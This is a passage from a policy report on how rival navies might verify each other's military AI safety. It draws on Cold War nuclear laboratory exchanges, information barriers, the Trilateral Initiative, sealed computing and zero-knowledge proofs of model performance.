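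Recipients also had to use the information only for the purposes of the agreement, but nobody could check whether they did. A Russian engineer who learned something useful about explosives would still know it when he went back to designing weapons. The real protection was the ban on classified information and each government's control over what its own side sent.

A steering committee from the energy and defence departments of both countries approved the programme. The committee and the group that drafted its proposals both decided by consensus, so any member could block a topic. The agreement barred anyone from suing over damage caused by using the information. Without that rule, a laboratory might hesitate to explain how it removes old explosives, in case someone followed the advice and got hurt. The agreement ran for five years and could be extended. Either government could leave with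 six months' notice, but sensitive information stayed protected afterwards.

### The 1996 protocol

By 1995 both countries were preparing to give up nuclear testing. At a meeting in London that December, Freedman asked Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy atomic energy minister, what worried him most about maintaining weapons without tests. "People," Ryabev said. Weapons would change subtly over the years, and engineers who had never designed or tested a bomb might not recognise the dangerous changes.

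President Bill Clinton responded in March 1996 with a directive meant to sustain the scientific competence of the people responsible for both stockpiles. In June, Ryabev and an American official, Victor Reis, signed a protocol in Moscow covering warhead safety, test-ban monitoring, and basic work on computing, experiments and materials. According to *Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions*, a set of slides on the programme, exchanges had to stay unclassified, avoid direct applications to warheads and benefit both countries.

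Washington deliberately accepted some transfer of capability. Ryabev said that the joint physics and computing work produced nothing that engineers could apply directly to a warhead, but that it helped the scientists who looked after Russia's weapons. The Clinton administration thought this would make Russia more willing to stop testing, but it would not transfer hardware. The Russians left a meeting between the two ministers believing that they would receive fast modern computers, which the State and Commerce departments then prohibited. Freedman recalled that this remained a sore point for years.

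Ilkaev had raised the safety of dismantlement in December 1992, but the laboratories didn't hold a formal workshop on it until June 2000. There the Americans explained how they used a well-known industrial solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to remove explosives stuck to other warhead parts, instead of removing them mechanically. A Russian stood up and said, "you have just given us a gift!" John Ruminer, who led the American delegation, went home confident that Russian dismantlement procedures were as rigorous as his own. That reassurance came from an account of a process (level 2).

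### How well the six levels fit

The exchanges reached every level, though nobody at the time thought in those terms.

| Level | What the laboratories exchanged |
|---|---|
| 1. Principles and policy documents | The agreement itself, and advice on what each country should publish about warheads |
| 2. Development processes | Procedures for dismantling warheads and for responding to accidents |
| 3. Evaluation methods | Ways to estimate risks and predict the effects of crashes and fires |
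| 4. Tools | Containers, blankets, rail cars and emergency equipment |
| 5. Data | Test results for a container, and lessons from a wildfire at Los Alamos |
| 6. Hands-on access | Trials of each other's systems for monitoring a warhead in its container |

The laboratories shared test data on containers in 1992, before they had agreed on any principles, but did not discuss dismantlement procedures properly until 2000. Progress depended more on how closely a subject concerned the inside of a warhead than on its place in the table. German Smirnov, a Russian chief designer who jointly led the working group on storage and transport, said that it could move faster because its subjects were the least sensitive. The group on dismantlement organised only one workshop on its main safety topic, which White attributed to the sensitivity of the subject. None of the participants describes handing over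 a record of how a warhead had failed.

The levels also have no clear place for the solvent. It is closest to a tool, but the Russians could buy it anywhere. The Americans gave them advice on how to use it, which is not a method for building or testing a weapon.

### Why it worked for a while

Ryabev and Ilkaev both stressed the choice of topics. Ilkaev looked for subjects that would be useful to Russia "while not touching on sensitive research areas". One was technical safety devices, where the Americans were ahead. Ryabev added that both countries had to benefit, or people would become suspicious. Ilkaev also thought it important that the top leaders had approved the work in as much detail as possible, which avoided most of the bureaucratic trouble. Nokes remembered plenty of such trouble on the American side, where every step needed agreement between several agencies and many officials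 still saw Russia as an enemy. For a time the laboratories also received no money for the work. Voznyuk admitted that his side had disguised some joint projects as part of a better-funded American aid programme.

Participants disagree about how much the money mattered. Yuri Barmakov, who directed a Moscow weapons institute, said that at first curiosity and "materialistic interest" motivated his colleagues, because even a modest contract was a great help. Voznyuk denied that money was the main reason. The benefits were uneven. Vorontsova said that Russia had meant to pay its share but couldn't afford to in the 1990s, and that the imbalance troubled the relationship throughout.

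### How it ended

The programme's success led the two governments to make it broader and vaguer when they renewed the agreement in 2000. They added cooperation on dismantlement in what White called a "deliberately ambiguous statement". This allowed the laboratories to study transparency, including ways for one country to confirm that the other was dismantling its warheads. The laboratories held dozens of workshops, but neither government ever used the techniques in practice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the laboratories also carried out more than 36 projects on nuclear terrorism, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*.

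Several Sandia engineers thought this growth had ruined the programme. New money brought in laboratories that didn't work on weapons, arms control crowded out safety, and the programme became less of an exchange. Russian officials were also unwilling to discuss the specific facts about warheads that transparency required. Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice president who had funded the early work, blamed government waste, as well as companies and former officials who hoped to profit. He thought what people called "nuclear tourism" had made Russia's security service less cooperative.

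Liability also became a problem because Washington wanted legal terms beyond the existing clause about lawsuits. In 2003 officials told Voznyuk's institute not to sign new contracts. The agreement expired in June 2005, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline*, and the last projects finished by 2009.

Laboratory scientists have an obvious reason to blame governments for all this. Their criticism of their own sprawling projects is easier to believe.

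### Did warheads become safer?

Some improvements are fairly concrete. Russia received equipment for moving warheads and dealing with accidents, and its engineers learned about the solvent. A Russian safety expert cited in the CISAC article said the exchanges had led his country to adopt new federal rules on weapons safety and emergency response. After a joint project on monitoring warheads, the Russian defence ministry used some of the technology at its own sites.

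It is hard to say how much of this the agreement itself achieved. Much of the equipment came through the separate aid programme, and Barmakov said that his institute didn't bother to distinguish between the two. Nearly all the evidence also comes from people who were proud of the work. White co-wrote the CISAC article, and Hecker helped start the laboratory exchanges that his book describes.

Accident records wouldn't settle the matter even if both governments published them, because serious accidents are so rare. Suppose that a country has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious accident with a warhead, and that an exchange cuts it to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without an accident is:

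without the exchange: 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

with the exchange: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

A quiet decade is likely in both cases, so it would say very little about whether the exchange had worked.

Brish gave the most direct testimony about safety cuts, recalling about twenty years later that without the American talks, safety "would have been unjustifiably ignored". Even if he was right, the exchange worked as assistance to Russia, which was short of money and had more old warheads than it could easily handle. Neither country was rushing to dismantle its weapons before the other did. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether an exchange can persuade two competing militaries to slow down.

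Evidence about leaks has a similar weakness. The CISAC article says that the projects didn't jeopardise either side's secrets, but the participants wouldn't necessarily know what the other side had inferred from the information they shared.

### The Chinese laboratories

The same three American laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) ran a separate exchange with China's nuclear weapons scientists. Washington had kept warhead safety off the agenda, so the scientists worked on protecting nuclear materials, controlling exports and monitoring a test ban. At its peak, the programme paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, and no money went to China.

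*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is an account of that program by a Sandia project manager who worked on it. The main project, a demonstration of how to guard and track nuclear material, opened near Beijing in July 1998. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the measuring equipment, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. An earlier workshop covered how American weapons scientists advise their government on export controls. A Chinese participant concluded that his institute should have the same role, because "the government has to listen to us". An exchange can evidently strengthen the experts on one side of a domestic argument. The workshop can't be credited with China's new export rules, though, because Beijing issued them that same week.

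In 1996 the Americans proposed that China join them in a study of the seismic waves from mining explosions. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the results could help others work out the size of its past tests. Foreign stations had already recorded those tests, and anyone who learned more about how the ground carried the waves could read the recordings more accurately. Navy B faces the same danger if Navy A has years of radar tracks of B's drones. If B mentions that a drone slows down when its model is unsure of a label, A can search the old tracks and count how often that happened.

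The Americans protected their secrets with several layers of control. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) explain in *The Cox Committee Report* that an interagency group approved every subject and a committee from the three laboratories supervised the work. Counterintelligence staff checked the Chinese visitors and briefed American travellers before and after each trip. Delegations brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if some members knew Chinese. The embassy in Beijing had to approve every visit.

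### The Cox Report

The programme ended despite all this. In 1999 a US House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information on America's most advanced warheads. Its report described the laboratory exchanges as a channel for secrets. The White House released some of the conclusions in January, with the administration's response, and the declassified report came out in May.

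Johnston and colleagues, a group of scholars and scientists writing for Stanford, found the report badly argued. It offered no evidence that secrets had passed through the exchanges and did not make clear how much China had learned from public sources or its own research. The main evidence for the alleged warhead thefts was a document that a Chinese agent had given the CIA, and it concerned only one design. Only 35 of the report's roughly 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons, because the committee took up the subject only in its last two months.

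The critics weren't neutral. Marco Di Capua, who wrote their chapter on the exchanges, was a Livermore physicist who had worked on the demonstration near Beijing. Hecker notes that Wolfgang Panofsky had long-standing ties with Chinese physicists. The suspicion of spying also had some basis. US intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. But a review under Admiral David Jeremiah, which the Stanford group quotes, couldn't determine how much of China's progress came from spying, contact between scientists, publications or its own efforts. Hecker thinks the popular story of "grand theft" underestimates Chinese scientists.

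There was probably some spying, but there is no public evidence that the exchange helped it. That made little difference in 1999. China pulled back first. In February its test institute told the Americans that joint work on the test ban would have to wait, and Sha Zukang, a senior foreign ministry official, cancelled a visit to Sandia, saying it would inflame passions further.

Even if careful controls prevent a leak, it is hard to prove to an angry legislature that none occurred. Di Capua and his colleagues had foreseen this and listed mishaps "real or perceived" among the dangers to the programme. Even the Cox committee had asked for a proper government assessment of the risks and benefits. A navy planning an exchange would do well to commission such an assessment at the start, from people who don't run the programme, and to show it to sceptical legislators before any scandal.

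Cooperation between the US and Chinese laboratories never fully recovered. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for them to resume work, beginning with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Official work on nuclear security has since broken down, and in July 2026 the centre hosted unofficial talks instead, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped organise them.

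### What carries over to military AI

Much of the WSSX agreement would suit the two navies with few changes. They could mark sensitive items, limit the number of readers, put both civilian and military officials on the committee, and start with projects too small to cause disputes. They could also learn from the agreement's later years and keep a safety programme from absorbing every other subject that officials want to discuss.

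Rival states would need to start building relationships on military AI safety early. Many of the Americans and Russians who started the warhead safety exchanges already knew one another from the joint nuclear tests of 1988, and Evgeny Avrorin, who led the Russian group in Yekaterinburg, thought this experience had made the later cooperation possible. RAND draws a similar lesson from the history of coded locks for nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts worked for a handful of government laboratories, but much of the knowledge about military AI belongs to private companies, which would have to agree to take part.

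The timescale is much less encouraging. Ilkaev waited seven and a half years for a workshop on the problem he had raised. The delay was tolerable because warheads change slowly, and a solvent that worked in 1992 still worked in 2000. A navy that retrains its ship detector every six months would go through 15 versions in that time. Ryabev's worry about subtle, unrecognised changes also applies to learned models, where they happen over months instead of decades.

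Russia in the 1990s was also an unusual rival because it was poor, was reducing its arsenal, and had asked for help. Vorontsova recalled that early contacts had reassured her side that neither country had a critical advantage in its designs, so there was no lead to protect. Kimmel argues that China's apparent race for nuclear parity is a closer parallel to AI, because a country has less reason to accept limits while it is still catching up. The Chinese exchange is therefore probably the better guide, and it lasted about four years and covered much less sensitive subjects.

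The hardest difference to overcome is that warhead safety is easier to separate from the weapon's capability than AI safety is. A stronger container or a coded lock protects a warhead without making it more destructive, but much of a patrol drone's safety depends on how well its model recognises ships, and that same ability makes it useful in a fight.

The navies could still copy the idea of "external means" by exchanging advice on putting out a battery fire, towing a drone that has lost contact, or making an armed one safe after it washes up on a beach. Such an agreement could protect sailors and fishermen on both sides, but neither navy would learn from it whether the other's drones can distinguish a supply ship from a warship.

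## Neutral third parties and proofs that hide the data

Navy A could learn whether Navy B's drones mistake supply ships for warships by reading B's test results, but B has good reasons not to show them. B might still share a conclusion, such as "our detector passed", if A could believe it without seeing the results. The navies could ask an outsider to examine the results, or they could use a machine or a mathematical proof that reveals only the conclusion.

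### Three jobs for an intermediary

| Job | What the intermediary sees | What Navy A receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hold failure reports and publish lessons | Full accounts of what went wrong | Advice such as "test your detector on ships at anchor" |
| Run an agreed test | B's model, or at least its answers | "Pass" or "fail" |
| Certify that B followed its own process | Test records, dates and signatures | A statement that B tested every version it sent to sea |

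NASA collects safety reports from American pilots and removes identifying details before sharing them. If only two navies shared reports this way, each could still guess whose drone had failed. An intermediary could prevent this by collecting reports from twenty navies and publishing a lesson only after several similar failures.

Running a test gives A the most direct reassurance, but it takes the most skill. Certifying a process is closer to an accountant's work, and it suits a model that changes every week, because the auditor can pick any release and ask for its records. But a certificate confirms only that B followed its process, which may be inadequate. If B's rules require ten trial runs in a calm bay, an honest auditor could certify B even if it never tested the system in rough water.

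An office that held both navies' failure reports would also be a prime target for spies, including those from third countries. The navies would therefore want an intermediary that learns as little as possible while doing its job. Nuclear inspectors have worked on that problem for decades.

### How an information barrier works

From 1967 to 1969, the United States tried very open inspections on its own weapons. Inspectors watched staff take apart 40 real warheads and 32 fakes, according to Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*. The officials in charge concluded that such inspections would reveal secrets, although new buildings and equipment could protect those secrets.

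Sometimes inspectors can measure something harmless instead. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the similar SS-25, which carried one. American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the closed canister, without learning anything critical about the warheads' design.

Experts later looked for an equally harmless way to check plutonium from warheads. They found none, according to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, so they turned to an information barrier. It works like this:

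1. The two sides agree on conditions, for example that an object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is of the kind used in weapons, and that there is at least a certain amount of it.
2. The owner places the object, in a closed container, next to radiation detectors.
3. The detectors take full measurements, which would give away secrets if anyone saw them.
4. A computer in a shielded cabinet compares the measurements with the agreed limits.
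5. A display outside the cabinet shows "pass" or "fail" for each condition, and nothing else.

The weapon's owner has to believe that the cabinet doesn't leak secret data, and the inspector has to believe that it doesn't show "pass" regardless of what is inside. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos tried to satisfy a Russian delegation on both points. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the readings visible, then hid the readings and measured a part from a real weapon. Afterwards they remeasured one of the samples, which the Russians chose. The scientists also showed that the system shut itself down if anyone tried to get past the barrier hiding the readings.

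One condition was that the part contained more than 500 grams of plutonium. The United States had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much, so the Russians learned nothing new about the bomb from a pass.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The most serious attempt to put an intermediary behind such a barrier began in Vienna in September 1996. According to a retrospective by Nicholas (2023) of Los Alamos, its founders were Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister who had asked for American help with warheads in 1991; Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary; and Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They wanted the United States and Russia to be able to place surplus weapons plutonium under permanent IAEA monitoring. Both governments already had voluntary arrangements with the agency, but these let them withdraw material at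 will.

The IAEA was an unusual intermediary because it wasn't allowed to learn the secrets it would be checking. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other states make weapons, and Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, explains that the ban logically covers an international agency too.

The three parties considered four kinds of check and chose the second least demanding. The IAEA would accept plutonium in secret shapes, but wouldn't try to establish that it came from a real warhead. An object would pass if it contained plutonium, had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and weighed more than a minimum agreed for each site. The experts chose sample sizes that would detect the removal of about 1 percent of the stock, an amount they thought could be strategically important.

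In six years, Russia, the United States and the IAEA produced a measuring method, a model legal agreement and arrangements for a first storage site in each country. The IAEA (2001) reported that Russian and American ministers met its head in September 2001 to review progress. By November the three parties had almost settled the legal text. The initiative ended a year later, when the governments called it a success and left each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar in Vienna.

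Shea mainly blames politics. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had replaced the presidents who backed the idea, and a separate agreement in 2000 on disposing of plutonium had drawn attention away from it. The two countries also disagreed about what to submit. The Americans wanted to offer whole warhead cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first.

The final report found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the work. That seems too optimistic, because nobody had settled who should build the measuring device. If the IAEA built it, the host would need to search it for hidden transmitters, which might take 18 months. If the host built it, the IAEA would worry that it was rigged. The experts preferred that the host build several identical copies, so that the IAEA could take one apart and keep the others under seal. VCDNP reports that Shea still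 described the problem as unresolved in 2014.

Scientists kept working on the device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argued that the legal text could still be a basis for new agreements. But a good device doesn't give a government a reason to use it. Hafemeister cites a similar explanation for why US–Russian talks on warhead transparency collapsed in 1995: both governments were reluctant to open their facilities, and the United States never offered Russia much in return.

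### A sealed computer

The two navies could put a ship detector behind the same kind of barrier. The full measurement would be the label B's model gives each image, and the condition might be that the model scored above 95 percent on an agreed test.

Some processors can set aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts everything in that area's memory, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it, and it can sign a statement of exactly which program ran there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to test a language model whose owner and tester don't trust each other. For the navies, the procedure would go roughly like this:

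1. Both navies read the scoring program and agree on it.
2. Each checks the processor's signed statement that the sealed area is running that program.
3. B sends in its model and A sends in its images, both encrypted.
4. The program runs the model on the images and counts the correct labels.
5. It releases one answer, "above 95 percent" or "not above", with fingerprints of the model, images and program. The processor signs the answer.

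A never sees the model, and B never sees the images. In ordinary testing, one side usually has to give something up.

Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard tests on a compressed model with 8 billion parameters, far more than a ship detector has. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and took about a hundred times as long. Most of the extra cost was because their sealed area couldn't use a graphics processor. They expect a version with one to cost as little as five times the normal price.

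Trust is a bigger obstacle than cost. Both navies have to trust the company that made the processor, because that company's secret key signs the result. In the experiment the company was Amazon, and the Chinese navy would be very unlikely to accept an American company's signature on an American test. The navies could run the test twice, on processors from two countries, and each could rely on the processor it trusted more. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that the secrets would then be only as safe as the less secure of the two machines.

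The manufacturers also don't guarantee protection against every attack. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the guarantee for one of its main AI processors. A navy that kept the machine on its own premises could attempt such an attack, so the navies should keep it on neutral ground under joint guard, and perhaps destroy it after the test. The AI company Anthropic is exploring a related safeguard for its own systems, in which outside parties check the sealed program and control the keys that unlock the data.

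Hiding A's images from B creates another danger. A could fill the test with pictures of its missile boats in a new disguise and learn from a "fail" that the disguise works. Someone B trusts has to look through the images first, so the machine doesn't remove the need for an intermediary.

### A proof instead of a machine

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), which is aimed at engineers who run AI systems, gives the example of a citizen who qualifies for a benefit by proving that her income is under $30,000 without revealing the exact figure. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes using such proofs to show that a hidden model is accurate enough on a given test set.

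B would first publish a commitment, a code that ties B to one model without revealing it. A would hand over the test images only after that, so that B couldn't train the model on them. B would then run the model and send A a proof that the committed model labels more than 9,500 of the 10,000 images correctly.

To make the proof, B's computer turns every step of the calculation into equations and encodes the whole record as a polynomial, a formula such as 3x² + 2x + 1. If B alters even one step, it gets a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If B has to answer at a point chosen at random from p possibilities, a false record escapes with a probability of at most:

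d / p

With a degree of a billion and 2^124 possible points, that is about 5 × 10^−29. Real systems combine many such checks and mix random numbers into the record so that the answers reveal nothing about the model.

A can check the proof on its own computer, so it doesn't have to trust a chip maker or a guard. But in this version B sees A's images, which a sealed computer could prevent.

### What the proofs cost

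These proofs were recently far too slow for large models. *FairZK* (2025) took 343 seconds to prove that a model with 47 million settings was fair. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older method took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a language model with 7 billion settings.

Newer systems handle much larger models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. It handled a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active at a time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor. The overhead is about 72 times compared with running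 the model alone, and up to 94 times under heavy load.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. These proofs don't hide the model, however. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters, so a navy should use them only for models that are already public.

Suppose B wants to prove how its planning assistant, a language model, answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs would take just over two and a half hours on one processor. But A would see every answer, because FlashProve proves replies one at a time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is closer to what the navies need because it proves one overall score for a hidden model on public test material. B would still have to change the proof to show only that the score is above 95 percent,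 which should take little extra computation.

The ship detector is a smaller model, but it reads large images. noze cites a result of 2.2 seconds per image on one processor core, for a classifier with 15 million parameters and 32-by-32-pixel images. At that rate, 10,000 images take about six hours. A 640-by-640-pixel image is 400 times larger. If the time grows in proportion, the test would take about 100 days on one core, or about a day on a hundred cores, which a navy could easily afford.

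### Is it the model on the drone?

A proof or a signed result covers only one model file, and B could deploy a different one at sea. For an online service, Schnabl and colleagues solve this by running the tested model in a sealed area too, so that each reply comes with evidence of which model produced it. This wouldn't work for a drone in the strait, because the drone doesn't send its labels to A.

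*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the most promising way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its settings in a few guarded places. That can't work if B copies the model onto 500 drones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses tamper-resistant devices, attached to AI chips, that could prove a model had passed its tests without giving the exact results. But such devices reveal nothing about data centres that don't have them, and they would reveal nothing about drones without them either.

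Providing evidence after an accident is more practical. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit. After a collision, B could similarly prove that the tested model had labelled a particular picture "open water". B would also need a camera that signs its pictures, because otherwise A could reasonably suspect that B had chosen a convenient picture.

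Even an honest B might test a slightly different model from the one it uses, because most proof systems need whole-number arithmetic and many models use fractions. Solberg's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original only 86.3 percent of the time. B could avoid the mismatch by installing the whole-number version on its drones, which is probably easier for a small detector than for a large language model.

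*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead checks random samples of the calculation that actually ran. This takes less computation, but at the default settings just under half of the calculation could be wrong and the reply would still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it is much too loose for a navy worried about misidentifying one supply ship.

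### What a pass gives away

The answer "above 95 percent" reveals little about B's score, but A could learn more by asking again with a different mark. If B agrees to prove whether its score is above any mark that A names, A can start at 50 percent and halve the remaining range with each question. Ten questions divide the range by 1,024, which gives A the score to within a tenth of a percentage point. The navies should therefore fix the mark and the number of questions before the first test.

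A must also know how often B has tried. Suppose B's model is right 94.5 percent of the time, and each test uses 1,000 new images. The model will get above 95 percent by luck in about 22 percent of tests. If B takes five tests and reports only a success, its chance of having one to report is:

1 − 0.78^5 ≈ 0.71

An intermediary could prevent this by publishing the number of attempts. B may dislike that, since four failures followed by a pass would show A roughly how good the model is.

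The 500-gram rule can help the navies choose a pass mark. If published ship detectors already score 90 percent on similar pictures, B reveals little by proving that its own model also reaches 90 percent. The navies could also test for the mistake they fear, for instance by requiring that B's model label fewer than 1 percent of A's supply ships as warships.

Refusing to prove the score for one condition, such as haze, would also be revealing. The two sides would do better to agree on the full list of conditions before either knows how its model will perform.

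### Who would both sides accept?

An intermediary needs to understand the tests, keep secrets and be acceptable to both governments. No existing organisation is strong on all three.

The IAEA shows that a UN-linked body can have its own inspectors and, as VCDNP reports, authority in its statute for this kind of work. AI has no similar body. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 may not deal with military uses. A new agency would probably need a treaty, and the White House science adviser has warned against any drift towards global governance. The agency's staff would also come from many countries, which would make secrets harder to keep.

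Neutral states could move faster. Switzerland has long experience of carrying messages between enemies, and researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, helped build FlashProve. But when Switzerland joined the European sanctions against Russia in 2022, Moscow stopped treating it as neutral, and Beijing might have similar doubts. Singapore develops its own testing software and has good relations with both countries, but American warships use its naval base.

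A small country can become competent at verification without having weapons of its own. Norway has no nuclear weapons, yet it worked with Britain on ways to verify disarmament, a project in which Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008) took part. Because Norway is a NATO member, it would be more suitable as a model for a third party in US–Chinese work than as the third party itself.

The most skilled testers work for government institutes in Britain and the United States, which China wouldn't regard as neutral. Universities have the skill too, but they depend on publishing and employ people from many countries, which would make it harder to keep the data secret. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva is used to confidential work and has already run talks with Chinese experts on military AI. It could hold failure reports, though it would have to hire engineers to understand them.

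The published proposals deal more with methods than with institutions. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research suitable for rivals to work on together, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that sealed computing "may be highly applicable" to agreements between states. Anthropic suggests its proofs could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. None of these sources names an organisation that would test two rivals' weapons.

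*Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes closest. It proposes that experts from interested states develop shared tests for military AI, beginning with uses such as warning of a nuclear attack. It acknowledges that states may stay away to avoid disclosing what their systems can do. It also presents the plan as a way for the United States to lead on global standards and counter China's influence, which gives Beijing little reason to join.

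The navies may not need a neutral body to do every task. A team with equal numbers from each side could run the sealed computer, since neither half could change the program without the other noticing. An outsider would then do only the work that neither navy can trust the other to do, such as checking A's hidden images for traps and counting B's attempts. A few engineers from a Swiss university could do this without seeing B's model.
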